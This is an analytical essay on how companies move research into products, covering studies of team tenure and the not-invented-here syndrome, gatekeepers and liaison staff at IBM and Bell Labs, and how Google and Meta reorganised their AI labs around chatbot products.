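Y is the team's rating and X is its members' average time on the team in years. They estimated a = 4.89, b = 0.27 and c = 0.10. The term X^b rises quickly at first and then more slowly, which they attribute to members learning to work together. The term e^(−cX) falls by about 10% a year, which they suggest may be due to not-invented-here syndrome.

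The predicted rating rises from 4.4 after one year on the team to a peak of 4.9 at 2.7 years, then falls to 4.6 after five years and 3.4 after ten. Time on the team raises the rating at a proportional rate of b/X, which shrinks as the years (X) add up, and lowers it at a constant proportional rate of c. After one year, the gain is 27% a year and the loss is 10%. By five years the gain has shrunk to 5.4%, so the rating is falling. The peak comes when the two rates are equal, at X = b/c.

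The curve accounts for more than 80% of the variation, but only in smoothed data. Katz and Allen fitted it to moving averages of the ratings of teams with similar tenure, and this averaging removes most of the differences that tenure can't explain. The curve would fit the 50 individual teams much less well.

The exact peak isn't reliable either, since the three middle groups in the table have almost the same rating. The abstract of the published version, Katz and Allen's *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), describes performance as rising for 1.5 years, staying steady for a time and declining noticeably by five years. Three earlier studies they cite put the peak anywhere from 16 months to four or five years.

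Teams with long tenure also had older members, whose skills might have been out of date. Among the 30 teams that averaged at least 2.5 years, longer tenure was correlated with lower ratings (–0.39, where –1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When Katz and Allen adjusted for age, the correlation weakened to –0.28 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Age had almost no relationship with the ratings after they adjusted for tenure.

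*Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity* (Katz, 1982) considered whether the long-standing teams simply had weaker staff. Over the next five years, the company promoted 13% of the engineers on these teams to senior management posts, compared with 15% on teams of intermediate longevity. So the staff were probably about equally capable.

Their projects may not have been equally promising, though. Managers may have moved people from successful projects to new ones and kept others on problems with few good solutions left. In that case the poor projects would have caused the long tenure. Katz and Allen compared different teams over one 15-week period, so they could not see whether any one team's performance fell as it aged.

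### Whom long-standing teams stopped talking to

Among the same 30 teams, members of the longer-tenured teams talked less to professionals outside the company, such as university researchers and consultants (a correlation of –0.32), and less to each other (–0.39). Katz and Allen had expected a team that closed itself off to talk more among its own members. They suggest that people had become more specialised, or had settled into routines that left fewer problems to discuss. Contact with other teams in the lab, and with suppliers and customers, did not fall significantly with tenure.

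The evidence is mixed on whether established teams have less contact with the company's other divisions. The working paper's correlations show no clear decline, although its discussion section reports one. Katz's later paper divides the same laboratory's staff into 61 groups and reports that those averaging five years or more had much less contact with marketing and manufacturing than those averaging between 1.5 and five. Both results could be correct if contact fell only after about five years.

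Contact with other divisions may matter most for internal transfer. In the 12 development projects among the 30 teams, the correlation between tenure and ratings was –0.39, but it shrank to –0.20 when Katz and Allen adjusted for this contact. So the older development teams may have done worse partly because they had lost touch with the people who would make and sell their products. But 12 projects is a small sample, and the managers counted cooperation with the rest of the company as part of good performance, so a team that talked less to other divisions could have received a lower rating for that reason alone.

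Katz and Allen's study is good evidence that long-standing teams at one site talked less and got lower ratings, but much weaker evidence that they rejected outside ideas. Katz and Allen did not ask the engineers what they thought of outsiders' ideas or record which ideas they turned down. A team that stopped meeting university researchers might still have welcomed their ideas. The teams also worked in a research facility isolated from the rest of the corporation, so they were not the product engineers who decide whether to adopt a lab's results.

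### Asking companies and engineers about rejection

*In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, a 2011 discussion paper by Hussinger and Wastyn, examined resistance more directly, using a survey of 905 German manufacturers. Ninety of them said that internal resistance had delayed, cancelled or prevented an innovation project between 2000 and 2002.

The 617 companies that had used outside knowledge in their innovations were not significantly more likely to report resistance than the rest. Knowledge from suppliers, customers or universities made no clear difference. But companies that had used competitors' knowledge were about 35% more likely to report resistance. From the sample's average of 10%, that would be an increase to about 13.5%. The most profitable companies were the most likely to show this pattern.

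Hussinger and Wastyn argue that people compare themselves mainly with groups like their own, so accepting a competitor's idea hurts their pride more than accepting a supplier's. This is plausible, but the survey covered only whether resistance had held up projects, not whether employees objected to the competitors' knowledge. A company that copies its competitors may also be making larger changes, which employees could resist for other reasons.

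If they are right, a central lab should meet more resistance when it works on the same problem as a division's own engineers. Clagett, writing in 1967 from his experience at an engineering research centre, described notable resistance to new production processes that plant engineers had not developed themselves. Engineers have less reason to regard a solution as someone else's if they helped to choose the problem. According to Hussinger and Wastyn, Clagett recommended involving the plant engineers from the start, when the researchers were still defining the problem.

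In 2016, Hannen and colleagues contacted 5,000 research and development professionals and received usable answers about 565 projects that had involved an outside partner. Respondents rated the partner's information on six scales, such as relevant to irrelevant and trustworthy to untrustworthy. Projects with more negative ratings tended to use less of the partner's knowledge (a correlation of –0.37) and to be less successful (–0.28).

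These correlations don't necessarily show bias. If a partner supplied bad information, a fair-minded engineer would have rated it low and ignored it, and the project might well have suffered. The same person also answered all the questions, so someone unhappy with the project may have marked everything down.

The average attitude was quite favourable, at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (most positive) to 7 (most negative), with 4 as neutral. This did not surprise Hannen and colleagues, because every project in the sample already involved an outside partner. About one project in ten scored well above neutral. But an earlier study of a chemical company found an average of only 3.7 even in the business units that were less open to outside ideas. Strong hostility to outside knowledge seems to be the exception, at least among people who answer surveys.

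Some people may hide their hostility to outside ideas or be unaware of it. So Antons, Declerck and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the not‐invented‐here syndrome*, developed implicit measures, which infer an attitude without asking about it directly. Hannen and colleagues compared their own rating scale with a test of this kind and found a correlation of 0.44. The two methods partly agree, but a questionnaire may still miss a good deal of the hostility.

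### Hiding where an idea came from

An experiment can separate bias from fair judgement by showing people the same ideas with and without their source. Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded by the person?*, did this at a large multinational technology company. They asked managers who regularly reviewed employees' proposals to rate 48 early ideas each, and 38 managers finished. The screen showed the proposer's name, unit and location for about half the ratings and nothing about the proposer for the rest. The managers did not know they were in an experiment.

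If managers favoured their own unit's ideas, hiding the source should have lowered those ideas' ratings relative to the rest. Across 1,837 ratings, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, which is practically zero. Hiding the proposer's location made no clear difference either. Dahlander and colleagues had predicted both biases before looking at the data, so they had no obvious reason to prefer this result.

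The experiment could still have missed a moderate bias, because the 95% confidence interval (–0.42 to +0.47 points) doesn't exclude favouritism of up to 0.4 points. Only about 240 ratings were of ideas from the manager's own unit. Dahlander and colleagues' online repeat had many more participants but tested only the effect of the proposer's gender.

Reitzig and Sorenson found in 2013 that middle managers did favour ideas from their own division. Dahlander and colleagues think the results may differ because managers in the experiment had no budget to divide and did not make the final choice, so they could give every idea a high score. Bias may appear only when managers have to choose between ideas.

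Adopting an idea is an even harder decision, because the receiving team has to commit engineers and money. In the experiment, each manager only had to spend time rating 48 short descriptions. The results therefore show that managers can judge an outsider's idea fairly when little is at stake for them, but not whether they would do so if their own team had to build it.

### When managers prefer outsiders

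Managers can also value an idea more because it comes from outside. In *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (2003), Tanya Menon and Jeffrey Pfeffer used case studies and survey data to argue that this preference is common, and gave two reasons. Learning from a colleague can lower a manager's standing if the two are competing for status, while learning from another company doesn't. Managers can also examine colleagues' ideas easily and so know the faults in them, whereas an outsider's idea is harder to get and can therefore seem special.

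Too much enthusiasm for outside knowledge can also do harm, as Lichtenthaler and Ernst pointed out in a 2006 review that Hussinger and Wastyn cite. A company may pay for something its own staff could have supplied, or ignore problems they would have noticed. More recently, OBHDP, a newsletter from a journal of organisational behaviour, described an article in which Hong, Venkataramani and Yang try to explain why managers resist some outside ideas and welcome others. As the title indicates, they focus on whether an idea offers a competitive advantage and whether it is compatible with the organisation.

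A central lab can suffer from both biases. A division's engineers may see the researchers as outsiders, while senior executives may see them as colleagues and remember their missed deadlines and failed prototypes. The company could turn down its own lab's invention and later buy a similar one from a start-up. IBM did something comparable when Jim Cannavino paid an outside company for database software instead of funding IBM's own developers, though he may have had other reasons.

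## Gatekeepers, liaison staff and rotating researchers

A receiving team that has no objection to outsiders' ideas can still fail to use one if it has only a report to work from. In *Technology Development*, Ralph Gomory (1983) describes a factory that made a complicated part in many steps. Only about 6% of the parts worked, yet nobody could find anything seriously wrong with the process. When engineers took the production workers' places and followed exactly the same steps, about 60% worked. Nobody had trained the workers to be precise enough. They sometimes put a screwdriver in a hole that a later step used for positioning, or touched a surface that something later had to stick to.

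Gomory, who directed IBM's research, points out that a simple idea is hard to keep secret, but a complete technology has so many details that people outside the field can't tell which ones matter. A skilled team can fill in the rest from a few sentences, while one that knows very little can't do much even with the simple idea.

A working prototype also leaves things out. In a magnetic bubble device, an early kind of computer memory, tiny pieces of metal have to be the right distance apart. In a factory, the distance may be off by 15%, the thickness of a layer by 5% and the magnetic field by 8%, and all of them change with temperature. Gomory says a device that works may still need a couple of years of redesign before anyone can manufacture it. During those years, the division's engineers will have questions that the researchers did not anticipate in their report.

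Requests from a division to a lab have the same problem. The need for a faster computer may reach a materials scientist as a request for a ceramic with a lower dielectric constant, which lets signals travel faster. The scientist may care more about ceramics than about computers. Gomory thought that putting the request in writing often made things worse, because it is hard to explain what matters without a conversation.

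*Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics* (Katz and Tushman, 1979) cites earlier research showing that engineers and applied scientists pass on technical ideas mainly by talking, not through reports or publications. Josephine Cheng, for example, had the System R papers but still needed the researchers to answer her questions.

They could do that only if they understood their own invention. In 1979 Cohen, Keller and Streeter studied 18 IBM projects, some that had moved successfully from research to a commercial product and some that had failed to. The textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation* ranks the factors they identified, and the first is that the researchers must fully understand the main technology. Eighteen projects at one company are too few for a reliable ranking, but putting understanding first makes sense, because researchers who don't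 know why their method works can't help much when it fails.

### Gatekeepers

In research on R&D, a gatekeeper is someone who brings outside knowledge into a team, not someone who blocks it. Thomas Allen, Katz's co-author on the study of 50 project teams, showed with a colleague in 1969 that only a few people in a laboratory did this. An engineer can do it without changing jobs, by reading widely, talking to outsiders and explaining what she learns in terms her colleagues use.

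According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the laboratory staff who communicated most read significantly more journals than their colleagues in nine of ten labs, and had more regular informal contacts outside the organisation in all seven labs with data on contacts. According to another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, gatekeepers seldom hold senior management posts, but they are easy to identify because everyone knows who they are.

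In *External Communication and Project Performance*, Katz and Tushman (1979) tested whether projects with gatekeepers performed better. They used 15 weeks of conversation records from the laboratory that Katz and Allen studied, divided into 61 projects. They counted someone as a gatekeeper if that person was in the top fifth for conversations both within their department and with people outside the company. Twenty of the 61 projects had at least one gatekeeper.

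Overall, managers rated those 20 projects about the same as the others. Differences appeared when Katz and Tushman separated the projects by type of work.

| Kind of project | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and the project's rating | Outside contact by project members |
|---|---|---|
| Research, such as new knowledge of glass physics | –0.47 | Went with higher ratings, with or without a gatekeeper |
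| Development of new products or processes | +0.51 | Went with higher ratings if the project had a gatekeeper, and lower ratings if it didn't |
| Technical service, such as cutting the cost of an existing product | No clear relationship | Same pattern as development |

Katz and Tushman attribute this to language. Development engineers define their problems in terms of their own company's products and habits, and develop a shorthand that outsiders can't follow, so they need someone who understands both sides. A physicist studying glass already shares methods and vocabulary with university physicists, so she does better to talk to them directly. For technical service, Katz and Tushman suggest that much of the expertise may lie with senior managers, who can link the group to outside sources themselves.

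The last column of the table suggests that gatekeepers also help their colleagues talk to outsiders. Among development and technical service projects with a gatekeeper, those with more outside contact still tended to get higher ratings after Katz and Tushman removed the effect of the gatekeeper's own conversations.

These are correlations from one laboratory, and a good project may attract well-connected people. It may also make its members well connected, because colleagues come to ask about it and those visits count as internal contacts, which are half of the definition of a gatekeeper. Most gatekeepers were also supervisors, so managers may have given the best development projects to the supervisors with the best contacts.

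But the research projects are harder to explain this way. It would require well-connected people to gather on good development projects and on poor research projects. That could happen, since a research project in trouble might send one member out to look for help. Katz and Tushman found no significant differences in age, education or time on the project that would explain the results.

A more serious limitation for internal transfer is that they measured contact with people outside the company, not between a lab and a division. The same difficulty probably exists inside companies, and according to a third MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, it arises whenever knowledge crosses an organisational boundary. If so, the pump company needs a gatekeeper in the pump division who can follow the physicist's work and knows what worries pump engineers. The division would then depend on one or two people who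 have their own work to do, and it would lose its connection to the lab if they left.

### Liaison staff

A liaison officer has the official job of connecting the lab with a division. Burton Grad's job at IBM Research was of this kind.

A liaison officer can carry schedules, budgets and requirements between the two sides and find out who ought to meet. Katz and Tushman expected administrative matters like these to be communicated best through a few people, such as supervisors, but thought technical problems needed contact between people with similar training or goals. A liaison officer who is good at arranging a test on a production line may be unable to explain why the film came off the metal.

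Appointing someone doesn't guarantee a good link, either. On the development and technical service projects in Katz and Tushman's study, the more that supervisors who weren't gatekeepers talked to outsiders, the lower their projects were rated. The opposite was true for supervisors who were gatekeepers. Perhaps the non-gatekeepers sought help because their projects were struggling. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a suitable job title is enough.

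Gomory also warned that long chains of people dilute and distort information. If each person passes on 80% of what matters, only about half of it is left after three people. A liaison officer who carries every question back and forth lengthens the chain, but can shorten it by introducing the researcher to the right engineer and letting them talk directly.

Even a well-informed liaison officer may not be able to remove the obstacle. Grad, for example, had no authority to cancel Eagle, IBM's universal database project.

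### How far apart people sit

A company can also make direct conversation easier by seating people closer together. Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, report that the probability that two engineers communicate regularly falls with the square of the distance between their desks. If two engineers 10 metres apart had an 18% chance of talking regularly, two who were 30 metres apart would have a 2% chance.

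In Allen's earlier measurements, the probability that two colleagues would talk had levelled off by the time they were about 50 metres apart. For everyday conversation, a lab in the next building may therefore be hardly better than one across the country. Critics often mention that Xerox put PARC thousands of kilometres from its copier engineers in Rochester. A separate building in Rochester would have made meetings easier to arrange, but it might not have led to many more chance conversations.

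Companies usually seat people together because they already work together, which would produce some of this pattern even if distance had no effect. But communication also falls with distance among people in the same department, so seating plans probably don't account for all of it. Allen and colleagues add that even engineers who sit very close together are unlikely to communicate unless they have some other connection. So moving a researcher's desk into a division that has no project for her may achieve little.

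In Allen's later data, people who worked farther apart both met and telephoned each other less. He had thought they might telephone more when they were too far apart to meet. In 2017, researchers who mapped collaboration on papers and patents also found that people were more likely to work together if they were near each other.

Electronic contact can still help. The MIT lecture on organisational boundaries compares design transfers from product developers to manufacturing engineers. Transfers needed fewer engineering changes when the two groups communicated more through their computer-aided design system. Both sides could look at the same drawing, which left less room for misunderstanding. This is another correlation, and the teams that used the system more may have been better organised in general.

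Allen's measurements of engineers predate the routine use of video calls and shared online documents, so a company can't use them to estimate how much it would lose today if its researchers and product engineers worked from home. Software developers may lose less than pump designers, since they can all open and run the same code, but they would still miss useful conversations that neither side would have thought to arrange.

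### Moving the researcher

In his lectures at MIT, Allen said that moving people was the most effective way to move knowledge, and he called the transfer of documents "at best, an auxiliary process." A researcher who joins the receiving team brings details that nobody wrote down, sees problems firsthand, and knows which former colleague to phone about them. IBM exchanged people between its San Jose research lab and the Santa Teresa software lab, according to the index to McJones's reunion transcript.

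It is hard to decide how long a rotating researcher should stay in a product division. If she returns to the lab after a year, she keeps her contacts there but may miss most of the problems in development. A one-year visit would have covered only about a sixth of the engineering of DB2. If she moves permanently, the division keeps her knowledge of the invention, but she gradually falls behind on the lab's newer work.

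Moving people in the other direction may work better than companies expect. In the MIT lecture on gatekeepers, the engineers who linked their organisation to foreign technology tended to be people who had worked abroad and come home. Visitors from other countries had many foreign contacts but too few local ones. By analogy, the pump division might learn more by sending one of its own engineers to the lab for a year than by taking in a researcher who knows nobody in the division.

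Researchers may also refuse to rotate. MIT Technology Review's *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks* (2001) reports that IBM once rewarded its scientists for contributing to science and to the company, but considered it acceptable to excel at only one. New researchers were advised to build a scientific reputation first, and researchers often declined to help move discoveries into IBM's businesses. Someone who spent two years at a factory would have had little time to publish.

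Michael Blasgen, who managed database researchers at IBM, remembered the priorities differently, though a physicist elsewhere in the company may have had another experience. In either case, a company that wants researchers to move has to promote the ones who do.

Citations to Bell's transistor patents did not depend on former Bell employees, which counts against Allen's confidence in moving people. But citations don't measure help with a production line, which is what a moved researcher is supposed to provide.

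### IBM's joint programmes

A joint team puts researchers and product engineers on the same project, so neither side has to hand over a finished result. IBM made this a regular arrangement. Frederich and Andrews write in *Innovation* that until the 1970s, IBM Research had few formal ties to any part of the company except corporate headquarters. The divisions were having difficulties and grew tired of contributing to research that brought them no immediate benefit. IBM responded with "Joint Programs", under which the lab got part of its budget from headquarters and had to get the rest from the divisions. IBM Research matched each dollar a division put in.

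Matching makes it easier to fund research that helps several divisions. In the earlier example, a project cost 10 and was worth 4 to each of four divisions, so at least three had to pay. With matching, the divisions have to pay only 5 in total, so two of them can pay 2.5 each and gain 1.5 each. One division alone would still lose 1, and a project that no division wants still gets nothing from this part of the budget.

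IBM moved people as well as money between its research labs and its divisions. Division employees worked in the labs and sometimes directed projects there, and researchers often moved their offices to a development or manufacturing site. If a product had quality problems or a customer had trouble with it, IBM could call in the researcher who had worked on it. Many researchers often stayed near IBM's sites in Burlington, Poughkeepsie and Endicott. This gave divisions help that a report can't provide, although Frederich and Andrews admit that the researchers were not enthusiastic about the changes.

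Accounts of the funding differ. eWeek's *IBMs R&D Work as One* describes the research as centrally funded. The balance may have changed over time, or eWeek may have counted only the headquarters share. In the same article, Paul Horn of IBM Research praises the joint teams and says that all of IBM's products begin as a joint effort between Research and the divisions, which is hard to accept literally for a company as large as IBM.

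Frederich and Andrews credit work across organisational boundaries with advances such as parallel computing, but they don't compare joint projects with similar ones that the lab did alone. Divisions would have been most willing to pay for projects that already looked likely to succeed, so the joint projects might have done well anyway. The joint programmes also didn't prevent every long delay, since they began in the same decade that System R waited for a product team.

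### Bell Labs inside Western Electric

Bell Labs had an even closer connection to manufacturing. According to the encyclopedia article *Bell Labs*, AT&T paid the lab's researchers and systems engineers, while Western Electric paid the Bell Labs staff who developed the products it would make. The manufacturer therefore paid for the engineering before a design reached its factory, and the engineers belonged to the same organisation as the researchers.

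Some of them worked in the branch laboratories inside Western Electric's plants. IEEE's *Bell Labs Celebrates 100th Anniversary* lists both Bell Labs and Western Electric among the largest employers in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Western Electric made transistors. An engineer in a branch laboratory could watch a production run fail and change the design without waiting for a report. But if Allen's measurements apply, she would have had fewer casual conversations with the researchers she had left.

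The transistor also had a leader responsible for getting it into the factory. Jack Morton had designed a microwave vacuum tube that was still in use in the national radio relay network 30 years later. Sparks says in the memorial tribute *Jack Andrew Morton* that Morton took charge of the team that developed the first practical transistor and introduced it to manufacture, soon after the device was invented. He had not invented the transistor, but he understood it well enough to suggest improvements and recognised very early that single-crystal material would be important. Unlike a visiting researcher, he had both technical knowledge and responsibility for the result.

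An essay that Slashdot excerpted in 2026 argues that this structure may have been Bell Labs' "ultimate secret" because the lab could move research into a huge manufacturing division and then into AT&T's network. That is plausible, but Western Electric also had a guaranteed market. A company whose customers can go elsewhere might get much less from copying the branch laboratories. The connection was also most useful for telephone equipment. The same essay notes that Bell Labs' managers saw no value in the Arpanet, the computer network that led to the internet.

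### Knowledge without authority

Morton's position was unusual because in most of these arrangements, the person who carries the knowledge has no say over the product plan. Gomory contrasts technical organisations, where the person with the power to decide often lacks the detailed knowledge to do so, with sales organisations, where the head of a region has usually sold products and run a branch office himself. IBM often dealt with this by forming a temporary task force of trusted technical people, who studied the question and reported to the person in charge.

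That can lead to a better-informed decision, but someone else still makes it. For System R, that was the product manager Bob Jolls, and the researchers were lucky that he chose to use their code.

Researchers on another project were less lucky. Gomory recalls a new printing technology that took longer and longer to get ready, until IBM gave up and shipped the product with a conventional one. The researchers still had plenty of ideas for fixing the new technology, and he believed them, but there was no time left to try those ideas.

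## How Google and Meta moved AI research closer to products

Google's experience with chatbots looks much like Xerox's with the Alto. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a kind of AI model that processes each word in a sentence in relation to all the others instead of one by one. Google later described two chatbots that used transformers, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, but did not open either to the general public. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also uses a transformer and soon became very popular.

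As with Xerox, this short version leaves out the products that did benefit from the research.

### Transformers in Search and Translate

Google tried transformers on translation almost immediately. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) looked for ways to combine the transformer with earlier machine translation designs. Six of the 16 authors had also co-written the transformer paper, so the people who understood the invention best were already working on a use for it.

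According to Synced (2020), by mid-2020 Google Translate had new models in which a transformer processed the original sentence and an older kind of network generated the translation. Google Research's *Recent Advances in Google Translate* reports an average gain of 5 points across more than 100 languages on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. Google had made other improvements over the same year, so the transformer does not account for all 5 points.

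Google adopted the transformer even sooner in Search. In 2018 its researchers released BERT, a transformer model that interprets a word using the words on both sides of it. Google began using it for English-language searches in the United States in October 2019, as Abril (2019) reported in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results*. Before BERT, someone who typed "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa" got pages for Americans visiting Brazil, because the old system gave too little weight to the word "to". Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* says BERT would help with one in ten searches in American English and calls the change one of the biggest improvements in the history of Search.

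The transformer went from a paper to Google's most important product, Search, in a little over two years. Xerox took six years to bring the laser printer to market after building the first working machine, though it had to manufacture the printer. In both cases the invention improved a business the company already had. Google's search engineers could test whether BERT gave better results, and the company didn't have to find a new way to charge for them. A public chatbot was a new kind of product, and Google hesitated over it much as Xerox had hesitated over the Alto.

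### Why OpenAI released a chatbot first

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a talk at Stanford that the company "for sure messed up" about eight years earlier by underinvesting in the technology behind chatbots and not taking it seriously enough (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". In September 2024, he had called Google "too timid to deploy" language models, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*.

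Brin's account is consistent, but he may not have taken part in the decisions. Nolan (2026) says in the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Brin came out of retirement to help with AI. Admitting to too much caution is also more comfortable for a founder than admitting to protecting advertising revenue.

Still, Google had far more reason to worry about mistakes than OpenAI did. Stanford's president, who interviewed Brin, said Google handles 10 million searches a minute. If a chatbot answered all of them and got one in 1,000 wrong, it would give 10,000 wrong answers a minute under Google's name.

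The risk to Google's reputation is hard to separate from the fact that the technology wasn't ready. When Google introduced BERT in Search, it admitted that the model's best guess for the state south of Nebraska was a community called "South Nebraska". A user can skip a bad suggestion in a list of search results, but a chatbot might offer it as the only answer. Cost was another obstacle. Some BERT models needed so much computing power that Google used its specialised AI chips to serve search results for the first time. If chatbot answers had cost one cent more per search, Google's costs would have risen by about $53 billion a year at 10 million searches a minute.

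These are good reasons not to have given every Google user a chatbot in 2020, but they are less convincing as reasons not to release a separate, clearly experimental product in 2022. ChatGPT also made mistakes, and people used it anyway, just as Oracle had found customers for a database that wasn't very reliable.

Google may also have held LaMDA back to protect its search revenue, which would be an example of the replacement effect. People who get an answer from a chatbot may have less reason to look at a page of search results and advertisements. Nolan writes that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared because it feared for its search business. But its managers were then reacting to a rival already on the market, so this doesn't show that they had held LaMDA back for the same reason. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for embarrassment, which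 Brin's remarks point to.

Google's division of AI research between two labs is a fourth possible cause. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind from London and continued to lead it after Google bought it for about $650 million in 2014, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. Splitting researchers and computers between the labs could have kept either from building a very large model, which could help explain the underinvestment that Brin regrets. But it doesn't explain why Google didn't release a chatbot once it had one.

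OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks Google could still have smashed OpenAI after ChatGPT's release if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). Altman benefits from presenting his company as an underdog, but Google did own many of the complementary assets a chatbot needs, including data centres and products that billions of people used.

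### Google merges its labs

In April 2023 Google combined Brain and DeepMind into one unit, Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. In their messages to staff (*Google DeepMind*), Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised faster progress from "one focused team" backed by Google's computing resources. Dean became chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and his first big project was the series of models that became Gemini.

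The merger also changed who decided what to research. Hassabis set up a Scientific Board to oversee the unit's progress and direction, led by DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu and with members from across the merged organisations. He also added a vice president of product to his leadership team, according to his memo *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023). The two labs now shared one set of priorities, and someone responsible for products could argue about them before the research was finished.

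Google Research, which had included Brain, stayed separate, but a year later its remaining model-building teams also moved to Hassabis's unit. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that putting this work in one place would simplify development and give Google's product divisions a single source of models. He gave Google Research a "distinct mandate" for computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Some long-range research could continue there, but researchers who wanted to build the largest models now had to work under Hassabis.

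Google then moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind too. Pichai expected this to improve feedback and get new models into the app faster, according to The Digital Insider's *Google announces restructuring to accelerate AI initiatives*. Companies that want research and products closer together often move researchers into the business units, as Philips announced in 2023. Google instead moved a product team into the lab, which at the pump company would mean putting the physicist's boss in charge of some of the pumps.

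Kavukcuoglu gained authority over products as well. In June 2025 Google made him its chief AI architect to lead AI-powered product development (The Star, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). In August 2026 he took over the daily running of Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who became its chair. Kavukcuoglu now led Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, and reported directly to Pichai (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). One person could now settle disagreements between researchers and the Gemini app's managers. Other executives still ran Google's older products, such as Search.

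### Did the merger make Google faster?

Nolan reports that Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, outperformed all its rivals and led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. NDTV, drawing on Reuters, says more cautiously that the industry saw the model as closing the gap. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. In 2024 Pichai had credited the merger with helping to speed up the Gemini models.

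Google released chatbots faster after merging its labs, but that doesn't show that the merger was the cause. The merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when Google was already under pressure to hurry. With its money and engineers, Google would probably have sped up however its labs were organised. Testing the merger's effect would require a similar company that faced the same competition but kept its labs separate, and there is no obvious candidate.

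The merged organisation also missed deadlines. In May 2026 Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it still hadn't done so in August. Google later shelved the model, according to United Daily News's *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). On 30 September it announced a successor, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

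Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from not prioritizing coding. One said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead in coding and in agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Google conceded that it had to improve in both areas. If the engineers are right, closeness to products may have been part of the problem. A lab that shares its company's priorities can deliver what existing products need and still miss what customers will want next, as Xerox managers did when they judged printers by pages printed. But these are the opinions of a few anonymous engineers, and a more independent DeepMind might have neglected coding too.

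### From FAIR to Meta's Superintelligence Lab

Meta has reorganised its AI research more often than Google. The company, then called Facebook, founded its fundamental AI research lab, FAIR, in 2013. In 2022 it moved FAIR into Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets. The next year it created a separate group for generative AI products, so FAIR was no longer the obvious place for research closely related to chatbots.

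In the summer of 2025 Meta restructured again and created its Superintelligence Lab under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, Meta planned an engineering organisation to work alongside Wang's lab. One of its two teams would build interfaces and tools, and the other would handle tasks, data collection and evaluations. Each manager would have up to 50 employees. The organisation would report to Meta's chief technology officer rather than to Wang, whereas Google put its Gemini app team under the head of its AI lab.

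Meta then reassigned a much larger group, about 7,000 employees, to four new organisations for AI tools and applications, according to a New York Times report relayed in Daily Tribune's *Zuckerberg pivots Meta deeper amid job cuts* (2026). The move came shortly before planned layoffs of about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of Meta's workforce. Meta also planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026, much of it on AI.

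Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026), less than a year after the restructuring. By August, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked a Meta model above Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest model Google had released. Here too, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new structure and how much from the money and the newly hired researchers. Some of those researchers may not stay. Albergotti reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had successfully launched Muse.

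### What researchers lost

Several DeepMind employees told Nolan that the August 2026 changes took away some of the lab's independence. One said "a lot of people are quite upset" about Hassabis's exit and DeepMind losing some of its separate identity. Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times, describes the aim as replacing a culture of scientific research with a business based on AI products. Google disputed that power was shifting from London to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

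Many well-known researchers left that year. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a leader of the Gemini project, went to OpenAI in the same week. Both men joined companies that depend on selling AI products, so the closer tie between research and products may not explain why they left. The employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public.

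Dean's departure is better evidence that some long-range work has moved out of Google. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that he left in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate research from hypothesis to analysis, starting with machine learning experiments. Google is a founding investor, so it may still profit from the work, much as Xerox did from the companies its researchers founded. But Pichai told staff only that Dean wanted to try something new, and Google might have lost him however it organized its research.

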